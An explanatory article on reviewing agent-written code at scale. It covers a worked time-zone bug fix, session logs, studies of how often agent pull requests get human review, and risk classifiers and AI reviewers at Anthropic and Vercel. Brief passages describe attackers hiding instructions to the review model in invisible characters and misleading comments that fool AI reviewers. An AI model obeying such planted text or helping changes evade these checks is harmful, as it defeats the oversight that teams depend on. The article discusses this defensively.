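# Reviewing agent-written code at scale, and keeping the prompts and conversations behind it

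## What does a reviewer need to know about a code change?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of it. Review depends on version control software, most commonly Git, which keeps a program's files together with a history of the changes to them. Since 2025, a growing share of changes has come from coding agents, AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands to carry out a programming request. A person types the request in ordinary language and corrects the agent where it goes wrong. Agents now produce more code than the people responsible for it can read line by line, and the ordinary version history does not include the conversations in which people gave the agents their instructions.

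### A ten-line fix

An invented example will serve to follow a change along its usual route. A company makes booking software for sports halls. A handball club in Vienna has its hall every Tuesday at 18:00, and in the last week of October, once the clocks have gone back, the calendar shows the booking at 17:00. Ruth, a programmer at the company, finds the cause in a function that works out next week's booking from this week's. The program stores all times in UTC, the international reference time, which has no summer and winter. The function adds 168 hours, the length of a normal week, but the week in which the clocks go back lasts 169. Her fix converts the stored time to the clock on the hall's wall, moves it on by seven calendar days and converts the result back to UTC:

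```
+from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

 def next_booking(start, hall):
-    return start + timedelta(hours=168)
+    # Keep the local hour, also when the clocks change.
+    local = start.astimezone(ZoneInfo(hall.time_zone))
+    next_local = local + timedelta(days=7)
+    return next_local.astimezone(timezone.utc)

+def test_booking_keeps_its_hour_in_october(hall):
+    before = datetime(2026, 10, 20, 16, tzinfo=timezone.utc)
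+    after = datetime(2026, 10, 27, 17, tzinfo=timezone.utc)
+    assert next_booking(before, hall) == after
```

This listing is a diff, which marks the lines a change removes with a minus and the lines it adds with a plus. The last four lines are a test, code that runs the program on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. Here the known case is Tuesday 20 October 2026 at 16:00 UTC, which is 18:00 in Vienna. The right answer is one week later, at 17:00 UTC, which is also 18:00 in Vienna.

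Ruth has worked on a branch, a parallel line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. She now saves the fix as a commit, which the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Using Git with coding agents* as a timestamped bundle of changes with an author and a message. Projects differ in how much they expect of the message. *Submitting patches*, the guide for contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, tells authors to describe the problem, its effect on users and then the change itself in plain English, so that a reviewer can check the code against the intention. Each change should solve only one problem.

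Next Ruth opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her branch into the main version. Each pull request on the hosting site GitHub has its own page. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the parts: the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment line by line. The checks usually include all the project's tests, to catch a repair for October that breaks March. A merge box shows which reviews or checks are still missing.

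Piet, a colleague, reads the diff and asks why the program does not simply store local times, which would make both conversions unnecessary. Ruth replies that the electronic door locks in the halls read the same stored times and require UTC. Under the Linux kernel's rules, a reviewer's question that doesn't change the code should still lead to a comment or a note in the change log, to help the next reviewer. Ruth adds a sentence about the locks to her commit message. Piet approves the change, and Ruth merges the ten lines into the program. If a hall's doors stop opening the next morning, the team can revert (undo) the change. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* covers reverting a whole pull request.

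### Catching defects and spreading understanding

A reviewer in Piet's place has to look for defects, such as wrong arithmetic, a test that covers the wrong case, or breakage in nearby code. He also has to understand the code, because he or someone else will maintain it when Ruth is on holiday or has left.

Google requires review for almost every change and, according to its book on its own practice, gives more weight to comprehension than to correctness. Automated tests and analysis tools already catch some defects. People read code many more times than they write it, and the reviewer is often the first person other than the author to see a change, so whatever confuses the reviewer will confuse others later. Before a change can enter Google's codebase, another engineer has to mark it "looks good to me", which means that the code does what its author claims and that a colleague can understand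 it. The change also needs two approvals related to upkeep. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and an engineer certified in the programming language checks the style, although one person often fills all these roles. Review also benefits the team as a whole, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists training newcomers and governance among its uses.

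A reviewer who does not know why a change exists will mostly find its shallow mistakes. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird report that developers at Microsoft found understanding the reason for a change the hardest part of reviewing it. Reviewers there read the description, tried to run the code, sent emails, and often went to talk to the change's author in person.

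Piet was in the same position. He could check the sums from the diff, but it didn't show who had complained, what the club had a right to expect, which other systems read the stored times, or what Ruth had tried and dropped. Her description covered the complaint, and he depended on her for the rest.

### What the history is for later

Suppose a new programmer wants to simplify those conversions two years later. She runs `git blame` on the file, which shows the commit that last changed each line, with its author and date. Git's *Appendix C* recommends the command for finding the person to ask about a piece of code. She reads Ruth's message on the commit and follows it to the pull request with Piet's question. Engineers at Google similarly look up when a pattern first entered the codebase, then open the review of that change.

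Another command, `git bisect`, helps when nobody knows which change caused a fault. The user names a version that worked and a version that does not. Git fetches the commit halfway between them, the user tests it and enters "good" or "bad", and the search continues in the half that must contain the faulty commit. In the worked example in Git's handbook, three tests are enough for about a dozen commits, and a script can do the testing so that the search runs by itself. The command is most useful when commits are small, because the user still has to find the bug within the faulty commit, which is much easier in ten lines than in three thousand. Contributors to the Linux kernel must also make sure that the system builds and runs after every patch in a series, because a colleague's search may stop at any of them. Whoever repairs the fault then cites the faulty commit in a "Fixes" line, which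 links the repair to its cause in the history.

These tools lead to a person, and they are useful if that person understood the change and can answer questions about it. The Linux kernel's "Reviewed-by" line depends on this too, since a reviewer who adds it declares, among other things, that they have taken their concerns to the submitter and are satisfied with the response. Projects that accept code from AI tools have since made the expectation explicit. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to the Linux kernel to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it; if they cannot, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, treats the contributor as the author whatever tool produced the text, and expects contributors to read all of it before asking for a review and to answer questions about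 it afterwards.

### The same fix with a coding agent

Suppose Ruth now gives the bug to an agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent gathers context, takes action, verifies the result and repeats this until the task is complete, and the user can interrupt at any point. Ruth begins with a prompt, which is anything a person writes to the agent, whether a request, a correction or an answer. She asks the agent to find and fix the cause of weekly bookings in Vienna coming out an hour early after the clocks go back. The agent also starts by reading the project's instruction file, which contains standing instructions and has a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Ruth's team has noted there how to run the tests.

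The agent searches the project, reads the booking code and runs the tests, which all pass. It writes a new test for the last week of October, which fails because the function returns 16:00 UTC instead of 17:00. It then starts rewriting the database to hold local times. Ruth notices, presses Escape to stop it, and types that the stored times must stay in UTC because the door locks read them. The agent undoes its edits and converts the times inside the function instead, but it uses the time zone of the company's server. While the agent is still working, Ruth types a second correction, that each hall has its own time zone and a customer in Lisbon has just signed up. Claude Code reads such a message as soon as the running commands finish and adjusts before its next step. A few minutes later all the tests pass. The agent reports that it found the cause, changed one function, added a test and ran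 all the tests successfully. Ruth opens the diff and finds the same ten lines she would have written.

Everything from her first prompt to that last reply is a session. The conversation is what she and the agent wrote to each other, and the self-report is the agent's closing message telling her what it did. The session log, which Anthropic calls the transcript, is the full machine record of the conversation and of every command, every file edit and their results. Claude Code writes it to a plain-text file on the user's computer, outside the project's folder. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through the agent's tools ends up in that file, including the contents of source files and any password a command prints. Except for sessions from the desktop app, Claude Code deletes the file after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it keeps the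 log for that time so that users can resume a session.

After the merge, then, the traces of Ruth's afternoon lie in different places:

| Trace | Where it is |
|---|---|
| The diff | Project history |
| The commit message | Project history |
| A line that names the agent as co-author, unless the team has switched it off | Project history |
| Pull request description, review comments, final test results | Hosting site |
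| The first prompt and the two corrections | Session log on Ruth's computer |
| The two abandoned attempts | Session log on Ruth's computer |
| Output of the test runs, including the failure before the fix | Session log on Ruth's computer |
| The agent's self-report | Session log, unless Ruth copies it into the pull request |

Piet could recover some of this with a little work. He could run the new test against the old code to confirm that it fails, since a test that passes with or without the fix doesn't show that the fix works.

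Programmers' dead ends were also missing from the history when people typed all their own code. Git allows authors to combine commits and rewrite messages, and Willison advises against treating the history as a record of what happened; he regards it as "a deliberately authored story". But the author remembered what the history left out, at least for a while. When an agent writes the code, the person using it can remember only part of what was left out. Ruth can repeat her own corrections if Piet asks, but the agent also made choices that she never noticed. It repaired the function that computes the bookings rather than the page that displays them, after a search had shown that reminder emails use the same function. If Piet wants to know why the fix was made there, Ruth has to look in the session log or guess. As long as the log exists, she can also resume the session and ask the agent. After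 that she can only open a new session, where the agent lacks the earlier conversation and has to work out a reason from the code, much as Piet would.

The commit message and pull request description therefore matter more, and agents often write those too. Willison used to insist on writing his own messages, but now finds the agents' versions generally good enough and often better than his. The engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, had the opposite experience and banned his team from using AI-written change descriptions. The descriptions went through details he could easily see in the code and left out the higher-level framing he needed to understand it. Such a description of Ruth's fix would explain that the function converts to local time and back, but would omit the door locks. A programmer simplifying the conversions two years later would then have no warning that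 storing local times instead would make the doors in Vienna open an hour late in winter and two hours late in summer.

Piet can read ten lines in a few minutes, whoever wrote them. A team whose agents open dozens of pull requests a day has to work out who can read all that code, and whether to keep the prompts, corrections and failed attempts behind it. These currently stay on someone's laptop for a month and then disappear.

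## How much agent-written code is merged, and who reviews it?

Estimates of how much code comes from AI vary with who is asked. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, more than 1,100 professional developers put AI's share of the code they commit at 42%. A 2026 survey of 400 engineers by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that most teams use AI for a quarter of their code or less.

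Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of data from the tools of 22,000 developers at companies that use Faros' analytics platform. Fewer than 1% of pull requests there came from agents that no person had started, yet developers accepted 60% of the code that AI tools produced for them. Most agent-written code at such companies probably reaches review in a pull request under a person's name.

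Pull requests opened by agents often go unmerged. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams; LinearB sells productivity measurement and AI code review. Teams merged 32.7% of agent-created pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. A quarter of the agents' pull requests waited more than 1,055 minutes (about 17.5 hours) for a review to begin, while a quarter of those written without AI waited more than 201 minutes. Once a review had started, the 75th-percentile time to merge was 382 minutes for agents' pull requests and 252 minutes for those written without AI. These figures for agents contradict LinearB's claim, on its web page for the report, that reviewers get through AI pull requests twice as fast.

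LinearB suspects that much of the gap in merge rates comes from ownership. An agent's pull request often has no human author who wants it merged and chases reviewers, and teams tend to give agents minor jobs from the backlog. A low merge rate may therefore reflect neglect as much as bad code. In a fairer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same authors wrote themselves in the same projects. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that research on acceptance is split, with some studies reporting higher rates for Claude and Codex than for people.

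### Merges without a human reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, also made the longest measurement of review. They sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and both agent and human pull requests between May and November 2025. They could still retrieve 2,860 of these projects, and collected their full history of pull requests up to February 2026, more than 2.5 million. They used fixed rules to sort the pull requests by author, based on traces such as the branch names that particular agents use. They counted any pull request without a trace of an agent or other bot as human, so the human group must contain some agent work.

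In mid-2025 these projects merged more than half of their agent pull requests with no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, while the rate for human pull requests stayed near 14%. A minority of projects produced the high early figure; in the median project, the unreviewed share was close to zero every month for both agents and people. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent pull requests merged all of them unreviewed, and by February 2026 that had dropped to 13%.

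Projects that skipped review also seem to have chosen which kinds of change to skip it for. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without a reviewer, 41% of refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rates ranged from 8% to 14% across all types. The median time between opening and merging an agent pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. This is consistent with more people reading the code, but a longer queue would cause the same delay.

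In these figures, a pull request counted as reviewed if any human took part in its discussion, even the developer who opened it.

### The developer who ran the agent

If Ruth opens a pull request with the agent's ten lines and is the only person to comment on it, it is debatable whether anyone has reviewed it. The answer matters a great deal for the statistics. Agarwal and colleagues worked out, for the average project over the whole period, which people took part in the discussion of merged pull requests:

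| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who used it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had one, against 48.0% of human pull requests. If the agent is a tool, like a compiler, that developer is an author checking her own work, and the share for agents drops to 25.4%, about half the human share.

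For finding defects, Ruth is somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer. She didn't write the lines, so she can read them with some distance, but she did write the prompts. If she forgot then that the company has a customer in Lisbon, she will probably forget it again when she reads the diff. For spreading understanding, the stricter count is the right one, because when only Ruth has looked at a change, at most one person on the team understands it.

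GitHub's labels don't establish who reviews agent-written code, because they depend on the product. Farrag explains that Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from a bot account, whereas Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor work under the developer's account. In Farrag's data, 53% of the review comments on agent code were on pull requests from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A developer who gives Copilot a task and then comments on the result is recorded as a reviewer, but would be recorded as the author after doing the same work with Claude Code.

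### Do reviewers get used to agents?

Even when a second person does review the code, they may read the fiftieth agent pull request less carefully than the first. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by comparing the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The data come from AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests that many studies use, restricted to projects with at least 100 stars.

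Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving. When reviews were ordered by the reviewer's experience, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

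Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless changes begin to inspect less closely. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect as closely as before, and they take the fall in comments as a sign of less inspection. But reviewers comment mostly when something looks wrong. All four main agents received updates during those months, and if their code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they concede that better code would make the rise in approvals rational.

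The paper's attempt to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from the effect of time is also fragile. Each person's number of reviews rises over time, and the median reviewer in the sample had only 17 reviews. Approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 percentage points. Copilot's pull requests come from a bot account, so some of the people counted as reviewers may have been the developers who gave it the tasks, and they may have learned to ask for things it does well.

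Yu and colleagues' result and Agarwal and colleagues' can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, so their data exclude pull requests that nobody reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a review took place at all, and much of the improvement they found came after July 2025, when Yu and colleagues' data end. Projects could have begun to review more of their agents' changes while each review became lighter. The Carnegie Mellon figures on comments are compatible with that, since 50.2% of agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones.

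### What people write in their reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) also used AIDev, and compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. AI reviewers, systems that read a change and comment on it, were the only reviewers for 58% of the agent pull requests that had any review, and for 53% of the human ones. Reviews by people alone were more common for human pull requests (25%) than for agent ones (8%).

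Human comments also differed between agent and human pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text patterns, which matched a manual check of 800 comments in 96.5% of cases. Comments that steered an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", made up 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests and 1.6% on human pull requests. Most of the rest fell into a broad class for review by people, which made up 65.5% of human comments on agent code and 93.6% on human code. Both shares overstate how much people assessed the code, because the class includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism.

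A steering comment can still rest on an assessment of the code, though. Ruth's most valuable contribution to the booking fix was telling the agent to keep the stored times in UTC. She could do that only because she had read the code and seen what was wrong with it, but if she had typed it into the pull request as an order to the agent, it would probably have counted as steering.

Human reviewers can contribute knowledge of the rest of the project. Farrag's October 2026 study measures how often their comments show it, using 92,042 comments that each opened a discussion on lines of agent code and came from someone other than the pull request's author. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named an existing file, function or other item that the change had not touched. One such comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." Coincidence explains little of this, since looking up the same names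 in unrelated projects of similar size produced matches for only about 1% of comments. The true share is probably higher than 6.5%, because Farrag's program found only an estimated 59% of such references on agent code.

The odds that a comment on an agent's pull request contained one of these pointers rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the project's code files, mostly between small and mid-sized projects. Farrag had expected agents to need more pointers as projects grow, because an agent works from the part of the code that it is given or finds. But the odds rose almost as steeply, or more so, for human pull requests in the same projects, and whether agents showed any additional rise depended on the statistical model. The rise may be entirely due to larger projects containing more for a reviewer to point to.

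### Duplicated code and friendly comments

Pointers to existing code matter because agents sometimes duplicate it. If Ruth's program had already contained a function for converting hall times and the agent had written another, every test would still have passed and the diff would have looked fine. Piet would have noticed only if he knew about the older function. Someone might later have fixed a bug in one function and left it in the other.

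In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of duplication, in which two functions do the same job with different code. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar behaviour should get similar numbers. They compared every new function in a pull request with all the functions already in the project, excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. The pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match. Agent pull requests averaged 0.287 and human ones 0.153. Traditional measures, such as lines added and code complexity, hardly differed between the two groups.

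All of that comes from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. To study reviewers' reactions, Huang and colleagues used a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects and had a language model classify the emotion in each comment. Comments on agent code were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human code showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues infer that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, so the duplication accumulates unnoticed.

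The duplication result is credible for crewAI, and it would be useful to measure duplication in other projects too. The inference about reviewers is much weaker, because Huang and colleagues did not test whether people were friendlier to the pull requests that contained duplicates. The comments may also sound neutral partly because around a quarter of the human comments on agent code that Duma and colleagues examined were instructions to a machine, such as "fix lint failure". The tone therefore doesn't show that people like the agents' code better.

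### Inside companies

The studies of public projects leave out most commercial software, where the evidence comes mainly from firms with something to sell. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lightest AI tool use with its two quarters of heaviest use. In the heavy quarters, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review, and the median review took five times as long. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 30% to 39%, and it covers all pull requests, whether people or agents wrote the code. Still, it is the opposite of the Carnegie Mellon trend. A shortage of reviewers could explain both the skipped reviews and the slow ones.

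In November 2026, LeadDev published a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored it. According to Kerner (2026), writing in VentureBeat, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

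In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents had seen reviews slow down since adopting AI (38%) than speed up (25%). These figures are based on respondents' beliefs about their own workplaces, and CodeRabbit benefits if readers conclude that review needs help. But the admission that reviewers miss details is probably more reliable than the 82%, because it is unflattering to the respondents.

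### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the share of agent pull requests that no human reviews vary widely. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* has the smallest of the available samples, with 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, an average of fewer than forty per agent. It records a human reviewer for 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests and 33.3% of Claude Code's.

| Source | Pull requests counted | No human reviewer on record |
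|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, all projects pooled, February 2026 | about 12% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, average project, whole period | 34.5% |
| Amplifying | Merged, May to June 2026 | 44.3% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, projects that also have human pull requests in the data | 70% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged or not, all projects with at least 100 stars | 84% |

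Sampling explains much of this spread. Duma and colleagues' figure fell from 84% to 70% only because they left out projects for which they had no human pull requests to compare. Their figures also include unmerged pull requests, many of which may never have needed a reviewer. The two Carnegie Mellon figures differ because the higher one includes the early months and weights all projects equally, regardless of how many pull requests each has.

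Bots also distort the counts, because some automated accounts look like ordinary users. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 supposedly human pull requests after finding that agents or other bots had created them. A study that skips this step will count bot activity as human review, or include agents' pull requests in its human comparison group.

The hardest problem is that people can review code without leaving a record. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read every line and approved it. None of these counts can include what Ruth did before she opened the pull request, when she watched the agent work, stopped it once and corrected it twice. A developer who works closely with an agent may do most of their checking at that stage.

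By early 2026, in active public projects that receive pull requests from both agents and humans, people were about as likely to take some part in reviewing an agent's change as a human's. For agents' changes, the reviewer was more often the developer who had requested the code, and other people wrote less about it. None of the studies of public projects counted the defects that reviewers missed, so it is unknown whether they now miss more. As teams inside companies used AI tools more, Faros recorded 54% more bugs per developer and more than three times as many incidents per pull request, but these figures cannot show whether reviewers missed more defects or received worse code.

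Agarwal and colleagues decided that counts like these could not show what causes them, so they studied what programmers say about review. They drew a random sample of 3,100 from 38,709 public articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the topics with supporting quotations, and then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links. Most of its paths run through two factors, how deeply a reviewer reads and how skilled the reviewer is. Agents raise the volume of code, so reviewers skim. Polished code makes reviewers less careful, and when nobody can explain the intention behind the code, they have to reconstruct it. Shallow reading leaves the team understanding less of its own program, which makes the next review harder. Distrust of AI code counteracts this, because a sceptical reviewer reads more slowly and catches more.

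The model consists of hypotheses from people who chose to write about the subject, including early adopters and vendors, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. It does show why merge speed is so hard to interpret. A team may merge quickly because automated checks handle routine changes and people review only the risky ones, or because its reviewers have stopped reading the changes. Agarwal and colleagues expect the wait to be shorter when only important changes require human approval, and longer when every change does.

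## How do teams review more changes than people can read?

In May 2026, Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its monorepo, a single repository that many of its projects share. By September it was merging more than 30,000 a day, according to Anthropic (2026), and Git had become such a bottleneck that the company built its own replacement. These figures overstate the growth a little, because the first is an average and the second is a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 changes a day is far more than people can read, since one day's changes would take 283 hours at a minute each.

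The team that develops Claude Code works in a separate repository, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., October 2026) describes how the team reviews that code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and without any rise in reverts or incidents. It counts human approvals and comments, and measures how long each pull request waits for a person. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because reading less code doesn't help if people then spend the saved hours on repairs.

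### From the author's computer to the users

If Ruth's company reviewed her booking fix the way the Claude Code team reviews its changes, much of the checking would happen before she opened a pull request. The agent would run the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. A second agent would read the diff in a fresh context, without having seen the conversation behind the code. The first agent once assumed that the server's time zone was the right one, and it might repeat such an assumption when checking its own work. The second agent would start without that assumption, but it would also lack Ruth's remark about the door locks unless she gave it the session log.

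Once the pull request is open, the required checks run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Several AI reviewers also search the change in parallel for bugs. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees only the findings that pass, ranked by severity. A separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge. In the review product that Anthropic sells, the check blocks a merge only if the customer sets that up.

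The vote should remove false alarms, but it removes none if the agents confirm every finding. The programmer behind the blog alexop.dev built a similar verification step, and its first version confirmed all 43 findings. In the revised version, a stronger model tries to refute each finding separately and treats it as wrong until the evidence supports it.

Agents often respond to the findings as well. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes authors on the team returning to a pull request to find that an agent has already fixed a problem a reviewer raised. With agents on both sides, one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process. When paddo ran a similar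 loop, every round turned up more bugs in how refunds were handled, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

Next, a classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Changes to some files always need a person's approval, and paddo lists billing, the program's automatic updater and the configuration of the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Ruth's fix could need any of these levels of approval, because it is ten lines long and has a test but determines when paying customers get their hall.

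The change then enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest version of main with the change applied. This catches changes that work on their own but fail when combined. If a colleague had renamed the `time_zone` field that morning, both pull requests would have passed their own tests, but once merged, Ruth's code would have referred to a field that no longer existed.

After the merge, new code stays behind a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a program on or off without changing the code. Anthropic's employees use it first, then users who receive the latest releases, and finally those on the stable version. The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

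### More merges, and a smaller share of reverts

Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes.

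These figures count against the fear that a large volume of agent-written code must overwhelm a team that reads little of it. They can't show that the review process caused the results, because there was no comparable team without it. The models that write the code also improved. Willison's dotted lines on Anthropic's chart mark the public releases of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Better code would have lowered the reverted share under almost any process, and so would splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. A team with many feature flags can also switch off a faulty feature and repair it later without recording a revert. Some faults merged in September may not have been found by mid-October, when the article appeared. Anthropic also sells both the coding agent and an AI reviewer, and it chose which months and measures to publish.

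Even if the process as a whole helped, the totals don't show how much each layer contributed. The tests and the gradual release may have produced most of the benefit, with the voting AI reviewers adding little. The team could find out by skipping one layer at a time for a random sample of harmless-looking changes.

### Sorting changes by risk

The classifier is the part of the process that saves people the most reading. An illustrative team shows how much. Six reviewers receive 30 pull requests a day of 400 lines each, and each of them can read 400 lines an hour. If one person reads every change, that makes 30 hours of reading a day, or five hours per reviewer, which leaves little time for anything else. Now suppose that a classifier sends 60% of the changes to nobody, 30% to one person and 10% to two:

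| People who must read the change | Pull requests a day | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| One | 9 | 9 |
| Two | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 15 |

Each reviewer now spends 2.5 hours a day on review, down from five. If the volume of changes then doubles, as it did on the Claude Code team within months, everyone is back at five hours, and the team has to send an even smaller share of its changes to people to reduce the load again.

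The harm from this approach depends on which changes the classifier gets wrong. The web hosting company Vercel has published unusually detailed figures in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model reads each pull request's diff, title and description, quotes the lines that bear on risk, and labels the change high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and always need human review. Styling, tests, documentation and refactorings count as low risk, and an agent may approve them. Any pull request that touches 100 files or more is high risk, whatever the model's label.

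Vercel's classifier labelled 93% of the data-integrity changes and 92% of the security changes as high risk. Some of the rest may have been harmless, but suppose the illustrative team has three truly risky pull requests a day and its classifier misses 8% of them. About one risky change every four working days would then merge without a human reader, or some 60 in a year of 250 working days. Over the same year, the team saves 3,750 hours of reading. It still saves time overall as long as the missed changes add less than 62.5 hours of work each on average. Most of those changes will be correct, and a person would have overlooked some of the faults anyway, so the average could easily be lower. But even if the average is low, one leaked customer database can do more harm than a year of saved reading is worth. Sending a harmless change to a reviewer takes one hour of this team's time.

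At Vercel, 671 low-risk pull requests merged without review, and the company reverted none of them. Another 513 were reviewed although they didn't need to be, and the company reverted two. This is good evidence that reverts are rare among changes labeled low-risk, and the true rate for those merged without review is probably below 0.6%. It is weaker evidence that review makes no difference, because nobody assigned the changes to the two groups at random. Engineers could ask for a review when they felt unsure, so the reviewed changes may have been harder.

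The classifier misses dangers that the text of the change does not show, because it defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken authentication. In Ruth's program, a later simplification that stored local times would look like a refactoring of a date function, and the door locks would not appear in the diff.

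Attackers could also write a change so that the classifier misreads it. Vercel removes invisible characters that might carry hidden instructions to the model, and it never lets the agent approve pull requests from first-time contributors. Vercel accepts that an attack may still occasionally succeed, and expects the damage to be one wrongly approved change.

When the Claude Code team's classifier mislabels a change, the change skips human review, but AI reviewers still read it. In Anthropic's example, an AI reviewer flagged the one-line change as critical. The error rate a team can accept from its classifier therefore depends on how much the AI reviewers find.

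### How much do AI reviewers find?

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 public projects. For each bug, the reviewer received the pull request that introduced it and a copy of the project from the same moment, but wasn't told there was a bug. A reviewer succeeded if the bug was among its five most serious findings. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

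Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and Opus 5 missed a fifth of those. The original review had missed the rest, which came to light only after the merge, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of them. An AI reviewer of this quality would catch many bugs that people miss, but not all the bugs they find, which is a reason to use both human and AI reviewers where the stakes are high.

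Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. Models may also have been trained on some of the public code, but not on the company's. The lower results are the better guide for most commercial teams. Yang and colleagues also found that misleading descriptions and comments fooled some AI reviewers, which is a serious weakness when an agent has written those as well as the code.

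The test measures recall, the share of known problems that a reviewer finds, and does not penalise false alarms among the five findings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore the project more improved it by up to 5.8% for about 10% more money. The Claude Code team's parallel voting agents may still be worth their price if they spare people many false alarms, a benefit the test does not measure.

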